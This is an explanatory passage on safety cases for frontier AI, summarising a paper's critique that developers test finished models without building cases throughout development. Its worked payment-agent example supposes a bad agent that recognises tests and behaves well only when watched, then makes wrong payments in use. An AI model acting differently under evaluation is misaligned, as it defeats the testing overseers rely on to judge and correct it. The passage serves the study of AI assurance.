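Some safety engineers think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object mainly to the timing. Safety engineers start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. In much of the work on frontier AI, researchers instead assess a finished model, and judge it safe to deploy if the developer has tested it and found nothing wrong. The paper compares this with aviation, where engineers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests.

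Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments that safety cases make. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence alone, and doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. Other work splits the safety case by stage, with a separate part for pretraining, for example, even though decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot cite other industries' success with safety cases as a reason to trust their own unless they use the methods that made those cases work.

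Their point about timing is strong. As the payment agent example shows, a clean test may add little evidence if the agent can recognize tests, and a safety case that consists only of testing has no other evidence to rely on. OpenAI's plan to require documentation during training, which came six months after the paper, answers part of the objection.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker, because AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues add that developers often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they may have to argue that a system is no worse than the one it replaces.

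Feakins and colleagues also discuss another objection, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides would probably prefer a developer that publishes an unfavorable test result to one that publishes an elegant argument without it.

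Keeping a safety case up to date also gives an assessor evidence that no test before release can provide. The company with the payment agent handles about 3,850 invoices a week. Suppose it worries that bad agents recognize 90% of tests, so it has only 92.2% confidence in the agent after testing. If it uses the agent for one week and confirms with its suppliers that every payment arrived, its confidence should rise to 99.8%, provided that the agent does not treat the trial week as a test too. A bad agent would make about four wrong payments that week, costing the company at most around €20,000. A developer cannot gather evidence this way for a model that might help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, because the first failure could be the disaster that the safety case was supposed to rule out.
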